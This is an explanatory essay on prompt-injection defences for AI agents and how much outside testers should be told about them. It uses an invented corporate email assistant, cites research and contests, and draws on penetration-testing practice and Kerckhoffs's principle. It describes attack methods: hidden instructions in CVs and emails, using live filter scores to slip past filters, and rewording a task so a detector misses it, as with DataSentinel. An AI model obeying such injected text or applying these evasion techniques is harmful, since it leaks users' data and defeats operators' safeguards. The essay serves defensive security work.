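# Should testers be told how an AI system is defended against prompt injection?

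## What protects an AI system from prompt injection, and what can a tester be told about it?

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The name dates from 2022. The problem has grown with the spread of agents, AI systems that can use tools to send email or run code, because an agent that follows the wrong instructions can take harmful actions as well as produce bad text. Organisations protect their systems in several ways, and many then ask outsiders to attack the protected system. These testers may be contractors, guests at a hacking event, or strangers answering a bug bounty (a standing offer of money for reports of flaws). Before they start, the organisation has to decide how much to tell them about the protections, from nothing to the source code.

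In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in material that the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and so needs no access to the system. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in which recruitment software uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

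Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that runs on a language model rented from a large AI developer. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail or an answer to a supplier, the assistant searches the mailbox, reads what it finds and can send replies. Anyone who knows an employee's address can therefore send an email that the model may read. An attacker might want the assistant to send the contents of another message, such as a confidential price list, to an outside address.

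The company is invented, but attacks like this exist. Microsoft issued a public vulnerability notice in 2025 for an email-based injection against its Copilot assistant, as Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues note in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). They built a similar simulated email assistant and ran a public contest in which 839 participants attacked it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email read like a colleague's routine note about paperwork, and it worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests.

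### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, attributed prompt injection to the practice of joining a developer's instructions to untrusted text and giving the model both together. Programmers prevent SQL injection, a similar flaw in databases, by passing the user's text separately from the query, so that the database never executes it. A language model has no separate channel for untrusted text. It receives the operator's instructions, the employee's request and the text of every email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it computes the next token. David C concludes that programmers may never be able to fully eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

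Developers label each stretch of the sequence as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models follow those labels internally. They trained small classifiers to read from a model's internal activity which source it assigns to a piece of text, and found that the text's style affected the assignment more than its label did. In one test conversation, text written in the style of the model's own reasoning but labelled as user input registered as reasoning with 85% probability and as user input with 2%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of sources was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

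Even with perfect labels, a system would still have to pick out the instructions that deserve a response. *RAISED* (2026) notes that the material an agent reads may legitimately contain instructions, such as a request to enter a confirmation code. An email assistant that ignored every instruction in every email would be useless, since the employee wants it to deal with requests like "please confirm by Friday". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current approaches to picking out the right instructions as best-effort heuristics.

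### The four kinds of protection

The easiest protection to add is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's request. For the email assistant, it would describe the job and the tools, and tell the model to read mail but never take orders from it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes placing similar reminders around the content that its Gemini assistant processes. A related technique, spotlighting, marks the untrusted text itself. In the email contest, the organisers wrapped each mail in delimiters with a random ending and replaced the spaces with a short random string.

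The details of a system prompt are its wording, its position relative to the mail, and any such marks, and they would fit on a page or two. If the protection works only while the attacker doesn't know some piece of information, such as a mark or a phrase, it is a secret-knowledge defence. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except a replaceable key.

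A filter is a separate program or model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. When an email arrives, the filter typically scores how closely it resembles an attack and withholds the email if the score exceeds a threshold. Another filter can check what the assistant is about to do. Anthropic's strongest setting, "auto mode", uses one check on what the tools return and another on the actions the model proposes.

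A stricter filter threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned the filters in their contest to block fewer than 5% of harmless emails. After the contest, they reran the filters on the attacks that had triggered the email tool, using settings that blocked none of their harmless test emails. A text classifier caught 60% of the attacks from the main phase, and a second language model prompted to look for injections caught 99.4%.

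The details of a filter include what it inspects, its rules or training examples, its threshold, and the score it gives to any particular email. If the filter is a language model, they also include its prompt. A tester can learn little from the filter's name alone. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) ran Prompt Guard 2, a filter that Meta has released publicly, on 8,400 professional-looking emails, where the two versions of a message differed only in one clause that asserted authority. The filter scored 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

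In training, the AI developer shows the model examples of injections with the right responses and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. One version teaches an "instruction hierarchy", in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything a tool returns. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google staff collect newly discovered attacks, generate variants of them automatically, and use these to harden the model and retrain the filters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that hierarchy training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

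When a model is trained to resist prompt injection, a tester can be told the training examples, the method, the test results and the model's parameters, also called weights. Nobody can read a rule off the weights the way they can off a prompt. Test results are readable but depend heavily on the test. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it by replaying attacks from their contest, 32% succeeded.

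An architectural defence is a limit that ordinary code enforces, whatever the model decides. The email assistant's code might block messages to any address not already in the thread, or hold every message with an attachment until an employee confirms it. David C passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues for putting limits outside the model because defences that try to spot malicious text are not a robust enforcement boundary. At Google, a central policy engine holds rules of this type, and engineers can change its configuration faster than they can retrain a model. The details of these defences are code, configuration files and lists of permissions, which a conventional security tester already knows how to read.

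### Two meanings of "white-box"

Penetration testing means attacking computer systems with the owner's permission. Testers call a test black-box when they are told nothing about how the system is built and defended, grey-box when they are told part, and white-box when they are told everything. The information they receive is mostly documents, configuration and source code.

Machine-learning researchers usually define "white-box" differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which a white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of the output the attacker wants, so a program can use it to search for an attack. The paper calls an attacker black-box if they can only submit text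 and see the output, with or without the probabilities behind it.

By that definition, someone who has read every line of the email assistant's prompt, rules and code is still a black-box attacker, though a penetration tester would call the same person's work white-box. The company can supply the documents and code, but it doesn't have the weights, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human attackers the details of any defence in the system, which a person can use without computing a gradient. Conversely, anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients while knowing nothing about the prompts and filters a company has added to it. "Weight-level access" is a clearer name for the machine-learning sense of "white-box".

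### Five levels of disclosure

For the email assistant, disclosure can go up in five steps, each of which includes everything in the steps before it.

| Level | What the tester receives | Name in penetration testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing except permission to attack | Black-box |
| 2 | A description of the defences | Grey-box |
| 3 | The text of the prompts and rules | Grey-box |
| 4 | Live filter scores, and the ability to switch defences off | Grey-box |
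| 5 | Code and weights | White-box, in both senses |

At level 1, the tester sends mail and sees only whether anything comes back. The tester learns almost nothing from a failed attack, because a mail that the model obeyed but a filter caught looks the same as a mail that the model ignored. In the main phase of the email contest, the defences flagged about 183,000 mails, of which 34,000 had made the model call the email tool. Another 180,000 mails escaped detection, but only 7,200 of those triggered the tool.

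At level 2, the tester has a description of the defences and can choose attacks to suit them. Someone who knows that a classifier screens incoming mail, and that code restricts the recipients, can read the published research on that type of classifier, set up a similar one, and drop any plan that needs a forbidden recipient. The contestants in *LLMail-Inject* worked roughly at this level. The organisers told them how each defence operated but withheld the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the name of the email tool. After each attempt, the organisers also told them which stages the mail had passed. That feedback is part of level 4, so real tests do not always fit a single level.

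At Level 3, a tester can look for gaps by reading the rules. For example, a rule that lets the assistant write to anyone already in a thread also lets it write to an attacker who started the thread, and the tester can notice this before sending any mail. If the same model is commercially available, the tester can also rehearse by loading the real system prompt into a private copy of the assistant and trying thousands of attack variants there.

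Live scores show a tester whether a change to a blocked mail brings it closer to passing the filter. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a mail scores 0.97. At level 3 the tester learns only that the filter blocked it. At level 4 they can see that one rewording lowers the score to 0.91 and another leaves it unchanged, so they can keep the first. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks this sort of feedback when they tested filters.

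Switching defences off shows which layer is stopping attacks. Gavish reports that Google runs its own simulated attacks with and without a given defence for this reason. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, with extended thinking on, attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios against either Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5 while auto mode was running. Without the safeguards, they succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 71 against Mythos 5. A tester who could attack only the complete system would have seen no difference between the two models' resistance.

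At level 5, the tester can use the source code to check whether the program enforces the recipient rule on every path by which a message can leave, which the text of the rule cannot show. Weights add gradients and a view of the model's internal activity, which Ye and colleagues used for their classifiers. Gradients help less in practice than one might expect, at least for now. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. A company that rents its model can share only the code at level 5.

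### Attack success rate and adaptive attacks

The usual measure of a test is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a tester draws up ten scenarios for the email assistant, each with its own mailbox and its own request from an employee, and sends 20 attack emails in each. Six of the 200 emails work, four in one scenario and one in each of two others. The success rate is 3% of attempts (6 out of 200) but 30% of scenarios (3 out of 10).

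Published results show the same spread. In a coding test of Claude Opus 5 with thinking on and no added safeguards, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attacks succeeded, but that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally weak, attacks would have succeeded in about 27 of them at that rate (40 × (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰)), so the successes must have been concentrated in a few weaker scenarios.

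Researchers can also count attackers instead of attempts. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of attackers who never succeed, and Abdelnabi and colleagues use the share of teams that eventually do. In the main phase of the email contest, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. But on the task that also required stealing a figure from another email, with the better-defended of the two models, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, and about 17% got past all the defences together.

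All these rates depend on where the attacks came from. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to defeat the particular defence in place. Suppose the 200 mails in the invented test came from a public collection that predates the company's filter. The tester then finds out which features the filter reacts to and writes 200 new mails without them. Thirty of these work, in seven of the ten scenarios. The success rate has risen from 3% to 15% of attempts, and from 30% to 70% of scenarios, with no change to the assistant.

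Willison quoted an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. On August 26, 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same product, running Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Five runs are far too few to estimate a general success rate, and Rehberger did not present them as an estimate. The two results are compatible because the evaluation measured resistance to one fixed set of scenarios. Even for scenarios of that same kind, 72 without a success cannot rule out a true success rate of about 4%.

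A tester who is told nothing about a defence can still adapt to it by trial and error, but this can take many attempts. In the email contest, the teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier and 506 against the language model acting as a filter, though the numbers varied enormously between teams. Those teams already knew in outline how both defences worked.

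## Why are penetration testers given inside information?

Companies paid testers to attack their software long before anyone connected a language model to email, and they faced the same choice about how much to tell the testers. Much of the guidance they follow favours telling testers a good deal, mainly because testers' time is expensive.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a penetration test into four phases. In the planning phase, the client and the testers agree on goals and rules. In the discovery phase, the testers work out what the target consists of and compare it with databases of known flaws. The attack phase comes next, and because a successful attack often reveals more of the system, the testers may return to discovery several times.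 Reporting runs alongside the other three.

Inside information mostly shortens discovery. Jisc, which runs the network that British universities and colleges use, compares the three kinds of penetration test in its members' guide, *Penetration Testing*.

| Engagement | What the client supplies | What the testers do with their time | Which attacker it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A web address or network address | Find out what is there, then attack it | A malicious outsider |
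| Grey-box | An ordinary user's account and access | Attack from a user's position | A disgruntled member of staff |
| White-box | Network diagrams and details of hardware, operating systems and applications | Go straight to the parts most likely to be weak | Someone with complete knowledge of the network |

A white-box test takes the most preparation, because someone has to collect the documents and check that they are still correct. In its guide *How to do penetration tests*, Britain's housing ministry expects its digital teams to share documentation such as up-to-date architecture diagrams before the test starts, and asks for three months' notice. A black-box test needs almost no documents, but Jisc points out that most testing companies charge by the hour, so in a black-box or grey-box test "you will be paying testers to discover information that you could have provided them". Jisc recommends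 white-box testing to most organisations as the best value for money, and warns that a black-box test may not be thorough in the time available.

Scarfone and colleagues instead base what testers are told on the kind of attacker the client wants to imitate. Testers simulating an outsider would get only the network addresses they may attack, and would have to search public sources for the rest. Testers simulating a malicious insider would get whatever a person in that position would have, usually a standard employee's knowledge but sometimes an administrator's. If the same people do both tests, the outside one usually comes first, because what they learned inside would give them "an advantage that would reduce the validity of the test".

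The two guides can give opposite advice about the same system. A university that wants a list of things to fix would follow Jisc and give testers its diagrams, while one that wants to know how far an outsider could get would follow Scarfone and colleagues and withhold the diagrams.

### Ten days against six months

Scarfone and colleagues observe that tests often have a narrow scope because testers have limited time, whereas attackers "can take whatever time they need".

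Suppose the company with the email assistant hires one tester for ten days at £1,000 a day. Twenty-four combinations of a way in and a harmful action are worth testing, such as an attachment that makes the assistant forward a message. The tester can try three a day and needs the last day to write the report.

In a black-box test, the tester spends the first four days working out which mail reaches the model, which tools the assistant can use and what sort of filter is in place. That leaves five days for attacks, enough to test 15 of the 24 combinations, at a cost of about £670 each. In a white-box test, the tester reads the documents on the first day, attacks for eight days and tests all 24. Even if the company's staff spend £500 worth of time collecting the documents, each combination costs about £440.

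A criminal who is willing to spend six months on the same assistant has about 125 working days. Four days of reconnaissance take up 3% of that time, compared with 40% of the tester's. Even if the criminal has to work slowly to avoid notice and needs 20 days, 105 are left. Withholding inside information therefore uses up a much larger share of the tester's time than of the criminal's, and a more patient attacker could still try the nine combinations that the tester never reached.

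The result depends heavily on the black-box tester needing four days to map the assistant. If mapping took half a day, the black-box tester would have eight and a half days for attacks, slightly more than the white-box tester's eight. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a skilled assessor could need many hours to review a system's complete security documentation. If the reading took three days instead of one, the white-box tester would have only six days for attacks, compared with the black-box tester's five. The time spent on reconnaissance is also useful if the company wants to know what an outsider can find out, which a white-box test cannot show.

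Some weaknesses are also hard to find from outside, however long the test lasts. For example, developers might give the assistant permission to delete calendar entries during a trial and never withdraw it. A tester who sends mail might never ask for a deletion, but anyone who reads the list of permissions will see it. Scarfone and colleagues consider a review of documents and settings more likely than attacks to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration, and suggest combining the two.

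For a similar reason, testers often get access as well as information. Jisc notes that a black-box test of a web application may cover only the login page if the testers can't get past it. It also tells clients to switch off intrusion detection (software that watches a network for signs of attack) during the test or to exempt the testers from it. Otherwise the software may block them before they have fully explored a flaw. Jisc would normally test the intrusion detection separately. For the same reason, a company might switch off the email assistant's filter for a tester.

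### What researchers found when they read the code

The arithmetic assumes that information only saves time. Researchers have compared what people and programs find in ordinary software with and without access to its source code.

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of the same web application, each built in 30 hours by a different professional team for a programming contest. The application was a small community site where members took a personality test and looked for people to contact. Finifter read the code of all nine versions in random order, which took about 26 hours in total, and confirmed each suspected flaw by writing an attack that exploited it. The researchers then tested each version with a commercial scanner, a program that sends test attacks to a running site without access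 to its code, and checked the scanner's findings by hand.

The two methods found 91 flaws altogether. Finifter's reading found 71 and the scanner found 39, but both found only 19 of them. Even that overlap is misleading, because 18 of the 19 were in a single application that had no protection against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code to run in another user's browser. In the other eight applications, the two methods found 58 flaws, and only one of those was found by both.

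The two methods were good at different things. Seven of the nine applications stored passwords insecurely. Finifter found all seven cases and the scanner found none, which is unsurprising, since a site that stores passwords badly can look normal from outside. He also did better on flaws that let a user bypass logins or permissions, while the scanner found more SQL injection flaws. Of the 20 flaws that Finifter missed, eight resembled others he had caught in the same application, so he had probably overlooked them. Another eight were in ready-made components whose code he had not read, and the remaining four were unlike anything he had found in those applications.

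In the experiment, a person who had the code found 71 flaws and a program that didn't have it found 39. Some of the difference may therefore come from human judgement rather than access to the code. The counts also give trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight.

Austin's master's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011), incorporates work with Laurie Williams and compares four methods on two much larger programs that hold patients' records. In one method, a program scanned the source code for suspicious patterns. The other three were attacks on the running system by an automated scanner, by people following their instincts, and by people following a written plan of 137 tests.

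The code scan found by far the most flaws, with 1,371 real ones across the two systems. Of these, the automated scanner found five, the testers working by instinct five and the testers with a plan six. But the code scan caught only six of the 100 flaws that the planned tests exposed. Most of those 100 were design faults, such as a failure to keep a proper record of who had looked at a patient's file. No single line of code is wrong in such a case, so a pattern search may have nothing to match. When *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* extended the work to a third health-record system, the methods again found largely separate sets of flaws.

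Having the code also created a lot of work. In one system, 98% of the code scanner's security warnings were false alarms, and Austin spent 18 hours sorting through 2,315 warnings to find 50 real flaws. In the other, 74% were false alarms. The automated scanner that never saw the code found more flaws per hour of human effort than the code scanner on both systems, with 22 against about 3 on the first and 71 against 32 on the second.

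That ranking may be partly due to how Austin counted flaws. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, using OpenMRS, a health-record system with almost four million lines of code. Their automated scanners raised more than 30 correct alerts for every distinct flaw, since one mistake in the code can show up on many pages. They suspect, but could not confirm, that the earlier work counted each alert as a flaw. If it did, and if the same ratio held, the 710 flaws that Austin's scanner found in the second system would amount to only a little over 20 distinct flaws.

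Elder and colleagues' own results favour people. Two code-scanning programs found 823 flaws, of which the researchers rated 142 as more severe. Students who explored the running system by hand found only 185, but 165 of those were more severe. Testers with a written plan found 37 flaws and the automated scanners 23. Exploration by hand was also the fastest method, at an average of 2.2 flaws an hour against 1.2 for the code scanners. The sets again barely overlapped, and the other methods found only one of the code scanners' 823 flaws.

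Exploration found so many flaws partly because 62 students took part. They found a hundred cross-site scripting flaws within a short period. Even so, the severity figures are a reason not to judge a test by how many findings it produces. A company that relied on the code scanners alone would have received 823 findings but missed most of the serious flaws.

These studies strongly support examining the code as well as attacking the running system, because each method reveals flaws that the other misses. They provide much less evidence about how a tester's results change when the client explains the defences, because none of them compared testers who were given the documents with similar testers who were not. The three health-record systems in the two studies described here were also open-source, so anyone who attacked them by hand could have looked up the code.

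### Tests that keep both sides in the dark

A client can choose what to tell its own defenders as well as what to tell the testers. Scarfone and colleagues call a test overt if the IT staff know about it and covert if only senior management does. The two choices are independent, so a company can give testers every diagram it has and still not warn the people who watch the network.

Overt penetration tests, which the organisation's staff know about in advance, are cheaper, safer and more common than covert ones. Scarfone and colleagues consider covert tests a poor way to find flaws. The testers have to slow down to stay hidden, which makes the work expensive, and they normally use only the most basic weaknesses that will get them in. Scarfone and colleagues do think a covert test gives a better indication of everyday security. Jisc observes that administrators sometimes tighten their settings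 before an announced test and restore the old ones afterwards, so the testers examine settings that are in place for only a week or two.

Some banks in the European Union must nevertheless pay for surprise tests. The European Central Bank published a common framework for these tests, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms selected by regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years.

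In a threat-led test, specialists first study which criminal or state-backed groups might attack the bank, how those groups work and what they could learn about the bank from outside. The testers build scenarios from this research and carry them out against the bank's live systems. Under the DORA rules, this attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers start with little or no inside information. A small control team within the bank knows about the test and can stop it if something goes wrong, but the staff responsible for detecting and repelling attacks don't know it is happening.

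Twelve weeks is much longer than a ten-day engagement, but testers can still get stuck. Suppose they plan to take over an employee's laptop, move from there through the bank's network, and reach the system that sends payments. After four weeks of deceptive emails, no employee has fallen for one. If the testers continue this way until their time runs out, the bank will learn that its staff are careful with email, but nothing about the security of its network or payment system. A real criminal group could keep trying for another year or bribe someone.

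The control team can therefore give the testers a "leg-up", information or access that lets them continue when they cannot advance on their own. In this case, it might give them control of one laptop. The testers then have eight weeks for the second and third stages. The report should state that they did not complete the first stage unaided.

Like a white-box test, a leg-up saves testers from spending their limited time on obstacles that a patient attacker would eventually get past. The difference is that the bank withholds the information until the testers have tried without it, so it learns both that the first barrier held for four weeks and what would have happened if it had not. Waiting takes those four weeks, and a company with only ten days for testing might reasonably prefer to hand everything over on the first morning.

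### Finding flaws or measuring an attack

How much a client should tell testers depends on what the client plans to do with the result. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, a page about the British government's scheme for approved testers, compares a penetration test to a doctor's health check that finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. Most patients would tell the doctor about any symptoms they already had. If the client wants to find and fix flaws, testers waste any time they spend rediscovering what the client already knows.

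A bank uses a threat-led test to find out whether a particular kind of attacker would reach its payment system, how long that would take, and whether anyone would notice in time. Telling the testers where the weak points are would make the first two answers unreliable, and warning the defenders would do the same to the third. But if the testers fail, the bank cannot conclude that its systems have few flaws, because the testers were only looking for a route to the payment system.

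The company with the email assistant might want a tester to find as many ways as possible to make the assistant leak a confidential price list, and it might also want to know whether its security staff would notice a leak. If the same tester does both jobs, the attack without help has to come first, because the tester can't forget the prompts, rules and code after reading them. The security staff shouldn't know about that first attack.

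## Does the rule against relying on secrecy apply to prompts and filters?

Explaining the defences saves testers time. Many security engineers would also support it on principle, because a defence that fails once someone understands it was already weak, and hiding it from testers only delays finding the weakness. They take this rule from cryptography, where a defender who publishes the whole design still has a secret key. Most defences against prompt injection have no equivalent of that key.

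### The rule in its original form

In *La cryptographie militaire*, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883) listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

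Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of a system's material parts, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. An army would have to issue these to many officers, and the enemy might capture a set in any battle. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to give up secret methods and accept only a method that its military schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy.

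Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs's second requirement often forget the part of the third about replacing the key. Kerckhoffs thought replacement essential but warned against counting on it during a long campaign.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included a similar rule, "open design", among eight principles for protecting computers. A mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and never on attackers not knowing how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret.

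Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that some people, especially those used to military security, disagreed that designs should be open. These critics accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret because secrecy makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected.

### Why a prompt is not a key

A good key is small, random and quick to replace. Seven random capital letters can form about eight billion strings, so an attacker is unlikely to guess the right one. If the string leaks, the defender can replace it with another that is just as good, and the leaked one becomes useless. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends the idea to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible and they should be easy to replace.

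The system prompt of the email assistant fails this test. Its wording is meant to make the assistant behave well, so an attacker can guess much of the content from what the product does. The company can edit the prompt in minutes, but must then check that the assistant still handles ordinary mail properly. More importantly, the new prompt has to describe the same job and limits, so it will resemble the old one. An attack written using the old prompt may work just as well against the new one.

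A filter's secret is the boundary it has learned between the emails it blocks and the emails it lets through. The filter's parameters determine this boundary, and nobody chose it directly. The company can move the threshold in a minute, but changing how the filter ranks emails requires retraining it. If most of the training examples stay the same, the new version will probably share many of the old one's blind spots. Both the prompt and the filter are more like the French army's code dictionary than like a key.

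Architectural defences fit the rule much better. Suppose the assistant's code blocks mail to any address outside an approved list. An attacker who reads that code still can't send mail to a new address unless the code has a bug. The secrets in this part of the system are passwords and access tokens, which the company can revoke. The company can therefore show a tester all the code and withhold the passwords and tokens, as Saltzer and Schroeder would recommend.

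### Don't rely on it, or don't lose it

Prompts and filters have no equivalent of a secret key, and one conclusion is that nobody should rely on them to stop a determined attacker. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, says in its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage that a system prompt should not be treated as a secret or used as a security control.

The company could break this advice in two ways with its email assistant. It would be using the prompt as a secret if it put a password for its customer database there. It would be using the prompt as a security control if it relied only on a sentence in the prompt to stop the assistant from forwarding the price list. It can fix both problems by storing the password where the model can't read it and enforcing the limit in code. Attackers can often extract the prompt, but they would then gain much less from it.

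Filters are harder to deal with in this way because their only purpose is to act as a control. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and they stop some unsophisticated attacks. A company can keep its filter but, when deciding what the assistant is allowed to do, assume that some attacks will get past it.

The other conclusion is that the secrecy of a prompt or filter deserves more protection than that of a key, because the company can't restore it. The company can replace a leaked random string to end the damage, but a criminal who obtains a copy of the filter can test emails against it in private until the company retrains it, and much of what they learn may still apply afterwards. This is close to the position of Saltzer and Schroeder's critics, who wanted a mechanism that would remain secure if exposed but still preferred to keep it secret.

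A company can act on both conclusions by designing the assistant as if attackers had read everything, while still not publishing the prompt. The first is a strong reason to inform testers, since otherwise the company can't know whether the defences work against attackers who know about them. The second is mainly a reason to limit how many people get the details. Kerckhoffs worried about systems whose details too many people had to know. Briefing one contractor adds only one person to that group, whereas a bug bounty that publishes the prompt adds an unknown number.

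### Random markers

Some defences against prompt injection have a key. In spotlighting, for example, the markers around each email can end in a random string, which serves as the key. If the assistant's code generates a new string for every email, the company can explain the whole scheme to a tester, or even publish it, without helping anyone forge a marker.

This key protects the position of the boundary between instructions and data, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat the text inside the markers as data. Someone without a cipher's key can't read the message, whereas a language model reads the text inside the markers whatever they look like. Whether it follows an instruction there depends on its training and the wording.

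When Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting with delimiters, a fixed set of older attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. They saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with such prompt-based defences and those that worked without them. Attackers therefore seem to have had little need to forge the delimiters.

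### Data Sentinel, a defence with a hidden key

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison with cryptography by building a filter around a key, which is a random string. The filter instructs a separate detection model to repeat the string and ignore the untrusted text that follows, such as an incoming email. The email passes if the string appears in the model's output. Otherwise, the filter treats the email as contaminated, on the theory that an instruction in it has diverted the model from its task.

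The detection model is given an instruction containing a key, followed by the email. The email passes if the model's output contains the key. In the experiments, the key was a random string of seven characters.

Researchers had already tried this method with ordinary models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, that older version wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts on some tasks and missed up to 21% of attacks that a program had optimised. They improved it by making the detection model more vulnerable to injections, so that an injection would more reliably stop it from repeating the key. The training alternated between two steps. First, a program searched for text that would get past the detection model and also mislead the main model, which does the actual work. Then the researchers adjusted the detection model so that it would fail to repeat the key when given such text but still repeat it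 when given clean text.

They tested Data Sentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarising. It raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of the existing attacks they tried. It also held up against three adaptive attacks, as long as the attacker's task differed from the one the main model had been given.

Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nearly everything, including the main model's parameters, the detection model and the wording of the instruction. They hid only the key and justified this as a standard assumption in cryptography. In principle, Data Sentinel meets Kerckhoffs's requirements well, since its inventors published the mechanism and a defender can generate a new key at any time.

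Nasr and colleagues nevertheless got past it in every case they tried. They gave the main model one of two tasks, judging whether a text was positive or negative in tone or deciding whether it was spam, and tried to make it do the other. A second language model generated attack texts and learned from their scores. With the best texts, the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy in both directions, about as well as with no defence. Liu and colleagues had reported reliable detection when the two tasks were different, as they were here.

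The attackers didn't need to find the key, and the example that Nasr and colleagues published doesn't contain it. The text in their example redefined the assigned task instead of openly overriding it, which they consider very hard to detect. Data Sentinel checks whether the detection model still repeats the key, and an email can pass that check while misleading the main model.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, trace the problem to the design. The key and the untrusted text are in the same prompt with nothing separating them, so an attacker's text can influence what the detection model does with the key even if the attacker has never seen it. Training the detection model to be gullible also made it easier to manipulate. Their attack, which needed neither the model's weights nor automated optimisation, reduced detection to as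 low as 1.5% and got the main model to do the attacker's task up to 88% of the time.

The sender of a forged message normally has no influence over the person who holds the cipher key. But Data Sentinel gives the attacker's text to the same model that is given the key, and uses that model's answer to decide whether to accept the text. A key is useful only if the attacker can't get the same result without it. MELON, another secret-knowledge defence that Nasr and colleagues broke, relies on a hidden prompt.

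The case supports telling testers how a defence works, but it also shows that information alone isn't enough. Liu and colleagues knew everything about their own system and used this knowledge to attack it, yet they missed a weakness that other researchers found within months of publication. A company using Data Sentinel could tell a tester everything except the current key, and would do well to hire a tester who had no part in the design.

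### When disclosure helps the defender more

Kerckhoffs's rule concerns what a designer should assume about the enemy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire asks when it is wise to reveal a defence. He starts from two slogans that can't both be right in every case. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while the American military warned in the Second World War that "loose lips sink ships". Swire's model rates a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. The examples below apply these cases to information the company with the email assistant might make public.

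| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The code that restricts recipients, in which reviewers may spot a gap |
| Military | High | Low | A fixed phrase that makes the filter trust an email |
| Information sharing | High | High | An email that fools a filter many companies use |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The name of a filter that attackers would expect anyway |

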